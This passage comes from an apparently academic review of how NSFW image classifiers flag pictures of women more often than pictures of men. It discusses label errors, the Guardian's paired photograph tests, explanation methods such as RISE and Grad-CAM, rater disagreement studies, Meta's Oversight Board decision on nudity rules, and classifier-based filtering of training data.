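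Measured miss rates also depend on whether the test pictures are labelled correctly. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent or controversial labels in popular NSFW test sets. They relabelled the pictures and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom have accepted them. VMODA is a moderation system that checks each picture against written rules using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. A platform can therefore change the category by editing a sentence instead of training a new network.

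Such models complicate an audit because they don't always return an answer. Bao and colleagues show an example in which one returned a refusal when asked whether a picture broke a rule against pornography. An auditor has to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag, a pass or neither. If refusals were more common for pictures of women, that decision could create or hide a gap in flag rates between women and men. Bao and colleagues claim that VMODA is up to 54.3 percent more accurate than commercial tools and academic methods, but that figure combines everyone, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the remaining mistakes fall more on women.

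### Measuring sexualised pictures with a skewed classifier

Some studies instead take a classifier's scores as correct and use them to measure how sexualised a collection of pictures is. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, did this with ImageNet, which researchers have long used to train image classifiers. They ran a five-class model on it, added up each picture's scores for hentai, porn and sexy, and averaged the totals for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Categories in which young women predominate had the highest averages. Bikinis had 0.86, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit 0.80 and 0.77, miniskirts 0.62 and bras 0.61.

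alex000kim's scheme has the same five labels, and its "sexy" label explicitly includes bikinis. If the model learned from labels like those, a high score for the bikini category mostly reflects the definition. These averages therefore don't prove that ImageNet sexualises women or that the classifier is skewed against them.

Prabhu and Birhane used the model's average scores to shortlist about 7,000 pictures, which five volunteers then examined by hand. All five agreed that 61 of the pictures were pornographic, exposed private parts, or looked like voyeuristic beach or upskirt photographs. These were fewer than 1 percent of the shortlist, so a high score by itself was weak evidence that a picture fit any of those descriptions. The search also can't establish how such pictures are distributed between women and men, because the volunteers examined only pictures shortlisted using the model's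 scores.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They generated 26,400 pictures of faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion and observed that the women had bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often than the men. They support this with NSFW scores, which also flagged the women more often. The score again consists of hentai, porn and sexy, and the paper cites GantMan's model. The generators may well produce images of women in less clothing, but a classifier that tends to label women "sexy" would flag them more often even if the generators didn't.

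The problem is easy to put in numbers. Let $s$ be the true share of sexualised pictures in a group, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects and $f$ its false positive rate for that group. The share that it flags is

$$r = s\,d + (1-s)\,f$$

Suppose that 5 percent of a collection's pictures of women and 5 percent of its pictures of men are sexualised, and that a classifier detects 90 percent of the sexualised pictures in each group. If it has the same false positive rates as LAION's filter on Conceptual Captions, 18.5 percent for women and 0.7 percent for men, it will flag 22 percent of the pictures of women and 5 percent of the pictures of men. Researchers who rely on it will report that the collection sexualises women four times as often as men.

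Agreement among several such studies isn't independent confirmation, because the classifiers they test are related. Riccio and colleagues note that NudeNet's whole-picture classifier was first trained on 160,000 pictures labelled by Yahoo's model. The five-class network in Leu and colleagues' audit was trained on images collected with the same scraper as those for GantMan's model. If two related classifiers both rate pictures of women as more sexual, the reason may only be a mistake in the labels they share.

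One can get out of the circle by measuring the classifier's errors first. With $d$ and $f$ for each group, the formula gives the true share as

$$s = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

which returns 5 percent for both groups in the example. The values have to come from similar pictures, so the error rates for web photographs would not do for generated faces. Somebody would have to draw a random sample of the faces, women and men separately, and have people label them without seeing the scores.

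## Experiments that change or mask one element of a picture

An experiment can separate the effect of clothing from that of sex, at least for a single picture, which the error rates from Leu and colleagues' audit cannot do. The experimenter changes only one element, such as a garment, and compares the two scores. Other methods cover parts of a picture or construct a new picture to get the highest possible score.

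### The Guardian's photographs

The Guardian's investigation was the work of Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, and Hilke Schellmann, a freelance investigative reporter. They ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The photographs showed women and men in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical tests that involve partial nudity. Mauro and Schellmann concluded that the tools rated women as racier than men in comparable pictures. The article gives these results in detail:

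| Photograph | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two men in underwear | 14% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pregnant belly | 90% "sexually suggestive" | Very likely racy | Not reported |
| Breast examination | 82% "explicitly sexual" | Highest raciness rating | Explicit nudity |
| Bare-chested man in long trousers | Under 22% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
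| The same man wearing a bra | 97% racy | Not reported | Not reported |
| The same man with the bra held beside him | 99% racy | Not reported | Not reported |

The pregnancy and breast-examination photographs have no male counterparts in the article. They show that harmless pictures of women can get high scores, but not that similar pictures of men would get lower ones. A photograph of a doctor examining a man's chest would have been an obvious comparison.

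If the breast-examination photograph shows a nipple, Amazon flagged it correctly under its own labels, but Microsoft's 82 percent is an error under Microsoft's own definition of "adult".

The two underwear photographs show different people, women in one and men in the other, probably in different poses. The women presumably wore bras while the men's chests were bare. The 82-percentage-point gap could come from the bodies, the garments, the poses or some combination.

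### A bra on a bare-chested man

Mauro then tested Microsoft's tool on photographs of himself. The photograph with his chest bare scored under 22 percent. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra, even though it covered part of his chest, and to 99 percent when his chest was bare again and the bra was next to him. The difference between 97 and 99 percent is too small to mean much, but the rise from under 22 percent shows that a bra can raise the score without a woman's body in the picture. It also shows that the tool doesn't simply measure bare skin.

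If a bra alone can push a man's score to 97 percent, bras might also account for the women's entire 96 percent score in the underwear pair. The tool would still flag more women, even if it couldn't distinguish them from men, because women wear bras far more often than men do. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, objected that the tool treated an ordinary item of clothing as inherently racy.

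The test doesn't rule out that women's bodies affect the score on their own. Checking that would require photographs of a woman and a man in the same clothes and pose. Scores for a bra on a clothes hanger and for Mauro holding a vest would also help. Men with bras may be rare in ordinary photographs and more common in sexual or joking ones, in which case the combination of man and bra could affect the score more than the bra itself.

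Mauro's photographs identify a cause, but only for one man in one setting, so they don't show how often bras lead to wrong flags. The BBC ran many pictures from fashion websites through Google's tool, according to Grazia's *A Google Algorithm Seems To Think Brands Like Boohoo And Missguided Are Pretty ‘Racy’* (2019). The tool rated 8 percent of the women's pictures on high-street sites as racy, compared with 16 percent on fast-fashion sites and 2 percent on seven men's sites. But men's and women's sites sell different clothes and their models may pose differently, so these rates don't show what caused the difference.

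### Replies from Microsoft and Google

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, had her team investigate after the journalists contacted the company. She told the Guardian that the initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women.

Her statement is about a rate, so it doesn't contradict the bra test. A classifier could react strongly to bras and still wrongly flag women and men equally often, if something else caused enough wrong flags on men. But she gave no figures, and the rate depends on what Microsoft counted as a false positive. If the company considers women in underwear racy by definition, the 96 percent score wouldn't count as one.

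A Google spokesperson called the field "complex and evolving" and said the company keeps improving its SafeSearch classifiers. The quoted reply doesn't address whether the classifiers treat women and men differently.

The article mentions no dataset released by the journalists or Microsoft, so readers can't check how many of the hundreds of photographs fit the pattern or whether some pairs showed the opposite. Microsoft also made its tool harder to test. In June 2021 anyone could upload a photograph on its demonstration page, but by July the upload button was gone, and testers needed an account and some code.

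In *Does AI have a dirty mind, too?*, Migdał describes running 50 harmless optical illusions that look indecent at first glance through eight detectors, including Microsoft's and Google's. The article links to a spreadsheet of all 400 results, so anyone can check the scores. The detectors often disagreed about the same illusion. Because the pictures were hand-picked to fool people, the results don't give an error rate for ordinary photographs.

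### Why the LinkedIn posts don't identify a cause

In May 2021, Mauro published a LinkedIn post with a picture of two women in tube tops. It got 29 views in an hour, compared with his usual 1,000 or so. When he posted the same text with a different picture, it got 849. In another experiment, a photograph of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and one of two men got 655.

Gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance. It was reasonable to suspect a classifier, because Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Microsoft's tool had rated the women's picture as racy and the men's as not racy. But many things affect a view count. LinkedIn told the Guardian that it finds content that breaks its rules through automated techniques, human reviewers and member reports, and that its feed uses algorithms to bring up content that helps members to be productive. Someone may have reported the women's picture,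 or the feed's algorithm may have predicted that few people would respond to it. The article gives no LinkedIn score for either picture, and no evidence that LinkedIn uses the tool Microsoft sells.

Results from Instagram show that view counts can be misleading. AlgorithmWatch's *Undress or fail* reports that posts with women in underwear or bikinis were 54 percent more likely to appear in volunteers' feeds, and posts with bare-chested men 28 percent more likely. Instagram may still have hidden some pictures because a classifier rated them racy, as the Guardian suspects. If so, something else in its system outweighed that effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the classifier's scores and the platform's decisions, or at least many pairs of posts published at random times.

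### Pictures built to maximise the score

For a model that anyone can download, there is another way to find out what raises the score. Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, searched for pictures that Yahoo's network would rate as extremely NSFW. He used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a natural-looking picture, and looked for the list $z$ that gives

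$$\max_z \; D(G(z))$$

where $G(z)$ is the generated picture and $D$ is open_nsfw's score. The search works like this:

1. Start with a list of numbers and generate a picture from it.
2. Compute the picture's NSFW score.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number would affect the score, and change the numbers in the direction that raises it.
4. Generate a new picture and repeat.

Someone else had trained the generator on unrelated pictures, and its random output looked like abstract art and got low scores. Goh described the pictures it produced after the search as clearly pornographic. This is decent evidence that open_nsfw learned something about pornography, not just an accidental feature of Yahoo's pictures.

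Less predictably, the search for the lowest-scoring pictures produced hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thinks this reflects the harmless pictures in Yahoo's training set. Yahoo never released those pictures, so this result is one of the few clues to what they showed.

The network's last step explains how scenery can lower the score. It computes one value for evidence that a picture is NSFW, $n$, and another for evidence that it is safe, $s$, and combines them as

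$$D = \frac{e^{n}}{e^{n}+e^{s}}$$

If a photograph of a person has $n = 2$ and $s = 0$, its score is 0.88. If a background of green hills raised $s$ to 4 and left $n$ unchanged, the score would fall to 0.12, even though the person looked the same. Goh didn't test this with real photographs, but swapping the background would be an easy way to do so.

He also combined open_nsfw with a network that recognises places, and searched for pictures that would score highly both as NSFW and as "beach" or "concert". Many of the results scored 1. Some were explicit, while others looked innocent until the viewer noticed the body parts in them.

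Goh's search for extremes can't show how open_nsfw scores ordinary photographs. His pictures would look the same even if the network gave 0.6 to many photographs of women in swimsuits, as long as it gave its highest scores to pornography. He also doesn't compare women with men.

Similar methods have produced pictures that raise the scores of commercial services. *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* (Bailey, 2018) describes abstract prints that the artist Tom White designed using neural networks and a collection of adult pictures. One print looks innocuous to people, but Amazon's tool gave it 92.4 percent for "explicit nudity". White said that Google rated another print as adult and racy, and that Amazon's and Yahoo's classifiers also gave it high scores for explicit nudity. So the same shapes can get high scores from several companies' classifiers, even without a recognisable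 body.

LAION's filter and the safety checker both depend on CLIP. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues altered a picture until CLIP scored it as a good match for a chosen phrase. Some of the resulting pictures were NSFW, even for the phrase "a beautiful landscape". This suggests that CLIP's embeddings associate some harmless phrases with sexual material. It doesn't show that the safety checker often flags real landscapes, because these pictures, like Goh's, were made to score well with the model.

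### Covering parts of a picture

With a real photograph, one can cover part of the image and check whether the score changes. Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* (2016) describes such a test on an early version of the company's NSFW classifier. A program moved a 64-by-64-pixel square across the picture and recorded the score at each position. If covering a region lowered the NSFW score, that region had contributed to it.

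Clarifai found the resulting maps too blurry to explain much, so it also traced the network's calculations backwards to find changes that would make the network rate a picture as more pornographic. One was making a woman's lips redder. The network had learned to treat red lips and navels as signs of NSFW content, probably because too few of the harmless training pictures contained them. Clarifai notes that its ordinary accuracy test, on 428,271 pictures, would never have revealed the problem because the test pictures had the same gap.

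Random masking, the method of *RISE* (2018), replaces the single moving square with thousands of random patterns:

1. Divide the picture into a coarse grid and hide a random selection of its squares.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record the score.
3. Repeat with new random selections. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, used 4,000 of them on a grid of 8 by 8.
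4. For each pixel, average the scores of all the versions in which it was visible.

If $m_{ij}$ is 1 when version $j$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 when it doesn't, and $f_j$ is the score of version $j$, the pixel's value is roughly

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_j f_j \, m_{ij}}{\sum_j m_{ij}}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the same interpretation, leaving aside the blurred edges of the actual masks. Take an invented photograph with only two regions:

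| What remains visible | NSFW score |
|---|---|
| Face and torso | 0.80 |
| Face only | 0.70 |
| Torso only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The face's value is 0.75, the average of 0.80 and 0.70, and the torso's is 0.50, the average of 0.80 and 0.20. On a heat map, the face would be red and the torso blue. The torso's value is as high as 0.50 mostly because the face is visible in one of its two versions. Hiding the torso lowers the average score by only 0.10, compared with 0.60 for hiding the face.

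Random masking needs only a classifier's scores, so it could also be used on a commercial service. But it would require thousands of requests for each picture, and Google's five likelihood levels would hide any change too small to move the picture from one level to the next.

Grad-CAM, the other method that Leu and colleagues used, needs access to the inside of the network but not thousands of repetitions. A network of this type turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each with high values wherever the network detects a certain pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the porn score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and uses the average change as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result over the picture:

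$$H = \max\left(0, \sum_k w_k A_k\right)$$

Here $A_k$ is grid $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The map is usually made from the last grids. In the type of network that Leu and colleagues tested, these have only 8 by 8 squares, so the map can highlight the area around a mouth but can't single out the colour of the lips. Grad-CAM also estimates which regions matter without changing the picture, whereas masking measures what happens when those regions are hidden.

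### Faces, hands and food

Leu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the five-class network and random masking to LAION's filter and the safety checker. The harmless photographs they examined from the five-class network, all flagged with a confidence above 0.9, often showed hands or people eating, especially women. One Grad-CAM map centred on a woman's face. The researchers don't know why eating raises the score. The network may associate open mouths with sex, or it may react to close-ups of faces. They suspect that the amount of visible skin strongly affects the scores of both the eating and the hand pictures.

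For LAION's filter, the maps centred on the face in almost every picture, including some with a more sexual tone. In one photograph, the red area was around a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. Leu and colleagues conclude that women's faces are a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. The map supports this for that photograph, but the researchers give no count across the flagged pictures.

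The filter's focus on faces doesn't by itself explain why it flags more women. A face shows that a picture contains a person, and often whether that person is a woman. It also shows make-up, expression and age, and hiding the face removes all of these cues at once. The red lips in Clarifai's case suggest that lipstick might be part of the reason, although that was a different classifier. Changing only the colour of the lips in the flagged photographs would test this. Maps of harmless photographs of men that the filter passed would also help. If they centre on faces too, the filter may focus on faces in every picture.

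The safety checker's maps highlighted women's faces less often than the five-class network's did, and food more often. In pictures of people eating, the five-class network's maps centred on the mouth and face, while the safety checker's centred on the food. The safety checker's red areas covered sausages and the holes in doughnuts, which would be expected if it mistakes their shapes for body parts. The two classifiers can therefore flag the same kind of photograph for different reasons.

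These maps disagree with some earlier results on CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues summarise maps by Wolfe and colleagues in which CLIP's attention moved from the face to the chest when women were partially clothed. But the earlier maps come from a study of how CLIP matches pictures with emotions, while the newer ones concern an NSFW score, and the same region can matter for one and not the other.

Heat maps can yield a rate if somebody counts how often their highest point falls in a given area. *Women also Snowboard* (2018), a study of captioning programs, did this with photographs from MSCOCO, in which earlier researchers had outlined the people. It checked whether each map's highest point fell inside a person's outline when the program wrote a word such as "woman". Leu and colleagues also used photographs from MSCOCO, which marks points on people's bodies too, so they could have counted how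 often the highest point was close to the face, separately for women and men and for flagged and unflagged pictures.

### Whether the results still hold

The Guardian's cloud results date from 2021 to 2023. Its screenshots of Microsoft's page are from summer 2021, and GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, a report on a 2023 conference of investigative journalists, dates Mauro's bra test to January. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the paired tests on 2025 or 2026 services, so the old scores may not describe today's models. Amazon, for example, launched a new model in 2024. Doh and colleagues still cited the investigation in January 2026 as evidence that NSFW detectors tend to flag more women than men.

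*What counts as harm?* (2026) ran 100 pornographic thumbnails through several commercial services to test whether they recognise violence against women. The services missed strangulation but flagged guns.

HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on a company blog, provides the best evidence that old scores can go out of date. Its author ran the same 552 pictures through Google's SafeSearch in February 2025 and February 2026, and flagged every picture rated POSSIBLE or higher in any category. Wrong flags rose from 15 to 435, and wrong flags for raciness rose from 5 to 366. The post calls the harmless pictures "mouse images" and doesn't compare women with men. It reports that the pictures, thresholds and procedure stayed the same, so a change at Google is the most likely explanation, but the post can't establish the cause.

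A company may also run several versions at once. Schellmann advises reporters to ask whether a tool has changed and whether some customers still use the old version. Anyone who repeats Mauro's test should therefore record the date and model version with each score. They should also photograph more than one person. The test could include 30 women and 30 men, each photographed in the same T-shirt, in a bra, and in the T-shirt with the bra beside them. This could separate the effect of the garment from the effect of the person's sex and show how much both vary from person to person.

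## Whether a gap between men and women is an error: rater studies and the argument over standards

Photographing 30 women and 30 men in the same clothes could show that a tool gives women higher scores, but not that those scores are wrong. A score can only be wrong relative to a standard, and people who argue about these tools use different standards.

### Four standards for a wrong score

The easiest standard to apply is the developer's written definition. If it counts female nipples as explicit and male nipples as milder, a tool that labels them that way makes no mistake, even if the definition is unfair. The best argument for this standard is that the definition is public and fixed in advance, so customers know what they are buying, auditors don't have to rely on their own taste, and developers can't excuse a bad result by changing what the tool was for. But the standard works much better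 for a list of body parts than for Google's loose definition of "racy", which a developer could use to defend almost any flag.

One can instead compare the score with the judgement it should predict, either that of ordinary viewers or of a moderator applying a platform's rules. On this view, "racy" has little meaning beyond what people find suggestive. If most users of a website find a woman in a bra more suggestive than a bare-chested man, a tool that scores the two equally is inaccurate, and a gap between women and men may be correct. But it is hard to decide whose judgement the tool should predict. Abeba Birhane, a researcher on large visual datasets, told the Guardian that raciness differs between cultures and has no "single uncontested definition".

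Advocates of equal treatment hold that comparable bodies in comparable clothes and poses should get comparable scores. They can object even to a tool that predicts viewers' judgements perfectly, because predicting a prejudice accurately lets a website enforce it on millions of pictures. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also told the Guardian that if platforms hide women who are less covered, people get used to seeing women covered up, and this becomes the norm. Viewers' judgements would then partly result from the tools that predict them. The principle's weakness is that people disagree about what is comparable. Someone who thinks that a woman's breasts differ in kind from a man's chest can accept the principle but deny that it applies to the two. The principle also leaves open whether to flag both pictures or neither.

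Amazon's reply to the Guardian suggests a fourth standard. The company said that content moderation depends on geography, religious beliefs and cultural experience, and that Rekognition only returns labels for what it detects. Under this standard, the customer decides what is acceptable, and only a false or missing label is an error. This standard has much in its favor. No company can choose one standard of modesty for customers all over the world, and a label such as "Exposed Female Nipple" is true or false regardless of anyone's views on modesty. A customer who wants to treat women and men alike can apply one rule to the female and male labels. But "racy" and "suggestive" are already close to judgments about what is acceptable, and a customer who disagrees with a raciness score can't work out how much the bra contributed to it.

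### Three pairs of photographs

Suppose a tool flags the woman's photograph and passes the man's in each of three pairs. The table shows whether that result is wrong by each standard, using Amazon's and Hive's definitions and the nudity rule that Meta, Instagram's owner, had in January 2023.

| Standard | Topless woman, topless man | Woman in a sports bra, shirtless male runner | Pregnant belly, man's bare belly |
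|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Not wrong | Wrong, because the man passed | Wrong |
| Viewers or platform rules | Not wrong under Meta's rule | Wrong under Meta's rule; viewers may differ | Probably wrong |
| Equal treatment | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| True labels, customer decides | Not wrong if the labels are true | Wrong if a label is false or missing | Wrong if the label is "nudity" |

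Critics can object to the gap between the topless man and woman only on grounds of equal treatment. Amazon and Hive put female nipples in a stricter category than male ones, and Meta's rule prohibited uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding. Critics therefore have to argue that these companies' definitions or rules are unjust.

The example of the two runners, a bare-chested man and a woman in a sports bra, is more complicated. Amazon and Hive both have a category for a man's bare chest, so the man should get a label. The woman should get one too if a sports bra counts as underwear. By these definitions, leaving the man unlabeled is a mistake, but the developer could correct it by flagging both runners, which is probably not what most critics want. Meta's nudity rule gives no reason to flag the woman, because a sports bra covers the nipples, though some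 viewers may still find her more suggestive than the man. Advocates of equal treatment have their best case here, because she is wearing more than he is.

Carolina Are, a content moderation researcher who also teaches pole dancing, told the Guardian about a similar contrast on Instagram. In 2019 her pictures didn't appear under #FemaleFitness, even though the women there were exercising "in a very tame way". #MaleFitness was full of oiled men and seemed unaffected. She compared hashtags rather than classifier scores, so a classifier may not have caused the difference.

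The standards nearly agree that flagging a pregnant belly is an error. Amazon's list doesn't include bellies, so "nudity" would be a false label. Hive's definitions are, if anything, stricter about men's bellies. Most viewers presumably don't find a pregnant belly suggestive, though only a survey could confirm this. The main possible exception is Google's undefined phrase "sensitive body areas", which could include bellies.

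The high raciness scores that Microsoft and Google gave the Guardian's pregnancy photograph are therefore better evidence of error than the scores for women in underwear. Someone defending the underwear scores can say that viewers agree with them, but that defence is much less plausible for a pregnant belly. The Guardian also tested pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding. The tools rated some of them racy, nude or explicitly sexual, but the article doesn't match the ratings to particular pictures.

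### The Oversight Board and the female nipple

Meta's Oversight Board, an external body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised Meta's rule on female nipples in its decision *Gender identity and nudity* (17 January 2023). A couple who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures on Instagram to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. The pictures showed bare chests with covered nipples. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation. After the Board took up the cases, Meta called the removals errors and restored the posts.

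Meta's reviewers disagreed about these pictures. Automated systems flagged the second post three times. A human reviewer allowed it after each of the first two flags, and another reviewer removed it after the third. A classifier trained on these decisions would have received two "allowed" labels and one "forbidden" label for the same post.

The Board called the rule unworkable as well as discriminatory. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex quickly to decide whether nipples were female, and sometimes the person's gender identity to decide whether an exception applied. If they were unsure how to classify someone who looked female, they were to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule. A non-binary person could post a picture of bare nipples that would break the rule if a cisgender woman posted it. A classifier that receives only the pixels can't follow such a rule. Meta's policies also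 conflicted, because the nudity policy allowed topless pictures with covered nipples, but the internal guidance on solicitation treated covered female breasts as a sexually suggestive pose.

According to the Board, Meta reversed 21 percent of the nudity removals that Instagram users appealed between April and June 2022. This isn't the error rate for all removals, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they think Meta was wrong. The Board also cites a study in which up to 22 percent of the removed pictures of women's bodies were apparent false positives.

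The Board recommended criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender, after a comprehensive assessment of their effects on human rights. Its members disagreed about how far to go. Some wanted a nudity policy that makes no distinction by sex. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could then deal with intimate pictures shared without consent. A third group argued that human rights law permits distinctions by sex if the criteria are reasonable and objective. The Board cites surveys in which 90 percent of the victims of non-consensual sharing are women. Treating pictures alike could therefore still harm women more, which is a serious objection to equal treatment as a simple rule.

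Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, updated on 12 June 2023, says that the company would implement the recommendation "in part". Meta promised a focused internal review instead of the comprehensive assessment, and did not commit to a rule that ignores sex. It argued that attitudes to nudity vary widely around the world, and that allowing all nudity could expose women and gender non-conforming people to more non-consensual sharing.

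### Who labelled the pictures

Mitchell told the Guardian that straight men probably labelled the training photographs. She suggested that they may associate a man working out with fitness but consider a woman working out racy. The article also raises the possibility that the labellers came from places more culturally conservative than the United States or Europe. Both ideas are untested, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon haven't described the people who label their pictures.

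Researchers can still test whether such people would label pictures differently. In *Sex-specific but not sexually explicit*, 20 men and 25 women rated the sexual appeal of adults in dressed, blurred and naked pictures. The male raters found women more sexually appealing than men in all three conditions. In *The East Asian Erotic Picture Dataset and Gender Differences*, male Chinese students gave average arousal ratings of 2.65 to pictures of dressed women, 4.46 to semi-nude women and 5.39 to nude women. Female students' ratings of men did not show the same pattern.

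If labellers recorded only their own attraction, a panel of such men would produce the gap Mitchell describes. But raciness is different from appeal or arousal, and labellers with written instructions may follow those instructions instead of their own attraction. Women who know what their society considers racy might also label the pictures as the men do, in which case hiring more women would change little.

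### How women and men rated generated pictures

The largest relevant dataset is DIVE, from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). Its 637 raters belong to 30 groups, one for each combination of two sexes, three age ranges and five ethnicities. They rated 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each shown with its prompt, 300 of them in a category for sexually explicit imagery. Members of 20 to 30 groups rated each picture. They scored how harmful or offensive they found it, and how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4.

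| Raters | Average "harmful to you" | Average "harmful to others" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

The gap between women and men is statistically significant but modest. A randomly chosen woman has about a 55 percent chance of giving a higher "harmful to you" rating than a randomly chosen man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The gap between Black and White raters is almost twice as large, and age hardly matters. These averages cover all 1,000 pictures, including those showing violence or stereotypes, so the gap for the explicit ones alone could differ.

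Rastogi and colleagues also simulated decisions by small panels. For each picture, they drew five ratings from women and five from men, averaged each set and checked whether each average exceeded a threshold. After 100 repetitions, they kept the pictures on which the two panels disagreed in the same direction at least half the time. In each category of content, women flagged between 9 and 14 pictures that men passed, which is less than 5 percent of the 300 pictures in the explicit category. Women also flagged most of the pictures that men flagged.

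So the women were slightly stricter, but this is only weak evidence against Mitchell's suggestion, because a man can find a picture racy without finding it harmful, and a woman can call a picture harmful because it sexualises a woman. One rater quoted in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same ratings, objected to a generated picture of a secretary for roughly this reason, writing that a woman can sit at a table "without looking stereotypically provocative".

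Testing Mitchell's idea requires comparing ratings by the sex of the rater and the sex of the person in the picture. DIVE is public, so a researcher could sort its explicit pictures by apparent sex and make this comparison with fairly little work. A better test would have raters judge the raciness of ordinary photographs, such as those of the two runners.

Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. But the researchers deliberately chose pictures that had divided trained reviewers, so ordinary photographs would probably produce more agreement. Sexual pictures also seem less contentious than some others, since the 2024 report found that DIVE's raters and the trained reviewers disagreed less about them than about pictures with stereotypes.

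### Country and culture

DIVE can't test the guess about conservative places, because all its raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that people in different countries differed significantly in which kinds of content they considered more severe.

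*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports significant differences in what people found offensive between 25 of 28 pairs of world regions, even after accounting for age and sex. The differences shrank but didn't disappear when participants received a definition of offensiveness, so even a careful written definition may not make labellers in different regions agree. People from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries generally marked less as offensive. This makes it plausible that labellers elsewhere would flag more pictures overall, but participants weren't rating sexual pictures, and the results don't show that the extra flags would fall mainly on pictures of women.

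A shared background doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, researchers hired three raters for each of three dialects, all born and living in the dialect's country. In one group, one rater marked 33 percent of the comments as sexist and another marked 55 percent. Grading sexual content in text can be even harder. In *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016), people graded passages on a scale from harmless to "Adult/XXX", and their agreement on sexual content was 0.13, not far above chance.

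### What a single label loses

Most classifiers learn from one label per picture, so someone has to combine the raters' answers. Suppose that a share $w$ of the raters belongs to group A and the rest to group B, and that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that call a picture racy. The average is then

$$\bar{y} = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,p_B$$

Take two invented photographs and a rule that a picture is racy if more than half of the raters say so:

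| Photograph | Group A says racy | Group B says racy | 20 raters from A, 10 from B | 10 raters from A, 20 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a sports bra | 80% | 20% | 60%, racy | 40%, not racy |
| Couple embracing in bed | 60% | 60% | 60%, racy | 60%, racy |

With the first panel, both photographs average 60 percent and get the same label. But the groups agree about the couple and disagree sharply about the sports bra, so the label for the sports bra depends on whom the company hired. A network trained on these labels learns to classify the woman in the sports bra as racy, because the labels don't record that most of group B disagreed.

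Small panels also make the labels partly random. If 60 percent of possible raters would call a picture racy and three raters picked at random vote, the majority will say "not racy" about 35 percent of the time. Adding raters reduces this randomness, but it doesn't help with the sports bra if they come from the same groups in the same proportions.

An 80 to 20 split is much larger than the typical difference between women and men in DIVE, so replacing men with women would probably change far fewer labels than the example suggests. Differences between countries might matter more. Companies could find out by storing each vote with basic information about the rater. They could then give customers a separate score for each group. For categories such as "racy", this would strengthen Amazon's argument that the customer decides.

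## What happens when the scores select training data

The people who label the pictures used to train a nudity classifier also influence what other models learn. Developers of image generators collect hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, far more than anyone could look at, so many use such a classifier to exclude some of them.

If $C(I)$ is again the score of picture $I$ and $t$ the threshold, a dataset $D$ shrinks to

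$$D' = \{\, I \in D : C(I) \le t \,\}$$

A dropped picture takes its caption with it, and the new model never trains on either.

A wrong flag has different effects when a classifier filters training data than when it moderates a social network. The woman in a removed photograph won't find out, and she might be glad if she did, since few people ask for their photographs to be used in training. But if the wrong flags fall mostly on women, the new model is trained on fewer images of women, especially in the situations that trigger the classifier.

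### LAION's tags and other projects' removals

LAION mostly let others decide which pictures to filter out. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal material from LAION-5B, but they kept the 3 percent of pictures that their filter flagged as NSFW and published the score with each link. They warned that the filter would miss some harmful pictures and flag some harmless ones. They also advised against treating the unflagged pictures as safe enough for a product, and asked developers to state which tags they had used.

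Tagging flagged pictures instead of deleting them keeps the filtering reversible. Anyone who suspects the filter is skewed can look at what it flagged or choose another threshold. Outsiders can't check whose pictures are missing once a dataset's makers have deleted them.

For *RedCaps*, Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) collected captioned pictures from 350 Reddit forums, left out forums and posts marked NSFW, and ran a five-class model over the rest. They deleted every picture that the model rated as porn or hentai with a confidence of at least 0.9, about 87,000 pictures. When they looked at 5,000 of the detections, only 65 were NSFW. Most of the others were harmless pictures with pink and beige hues.

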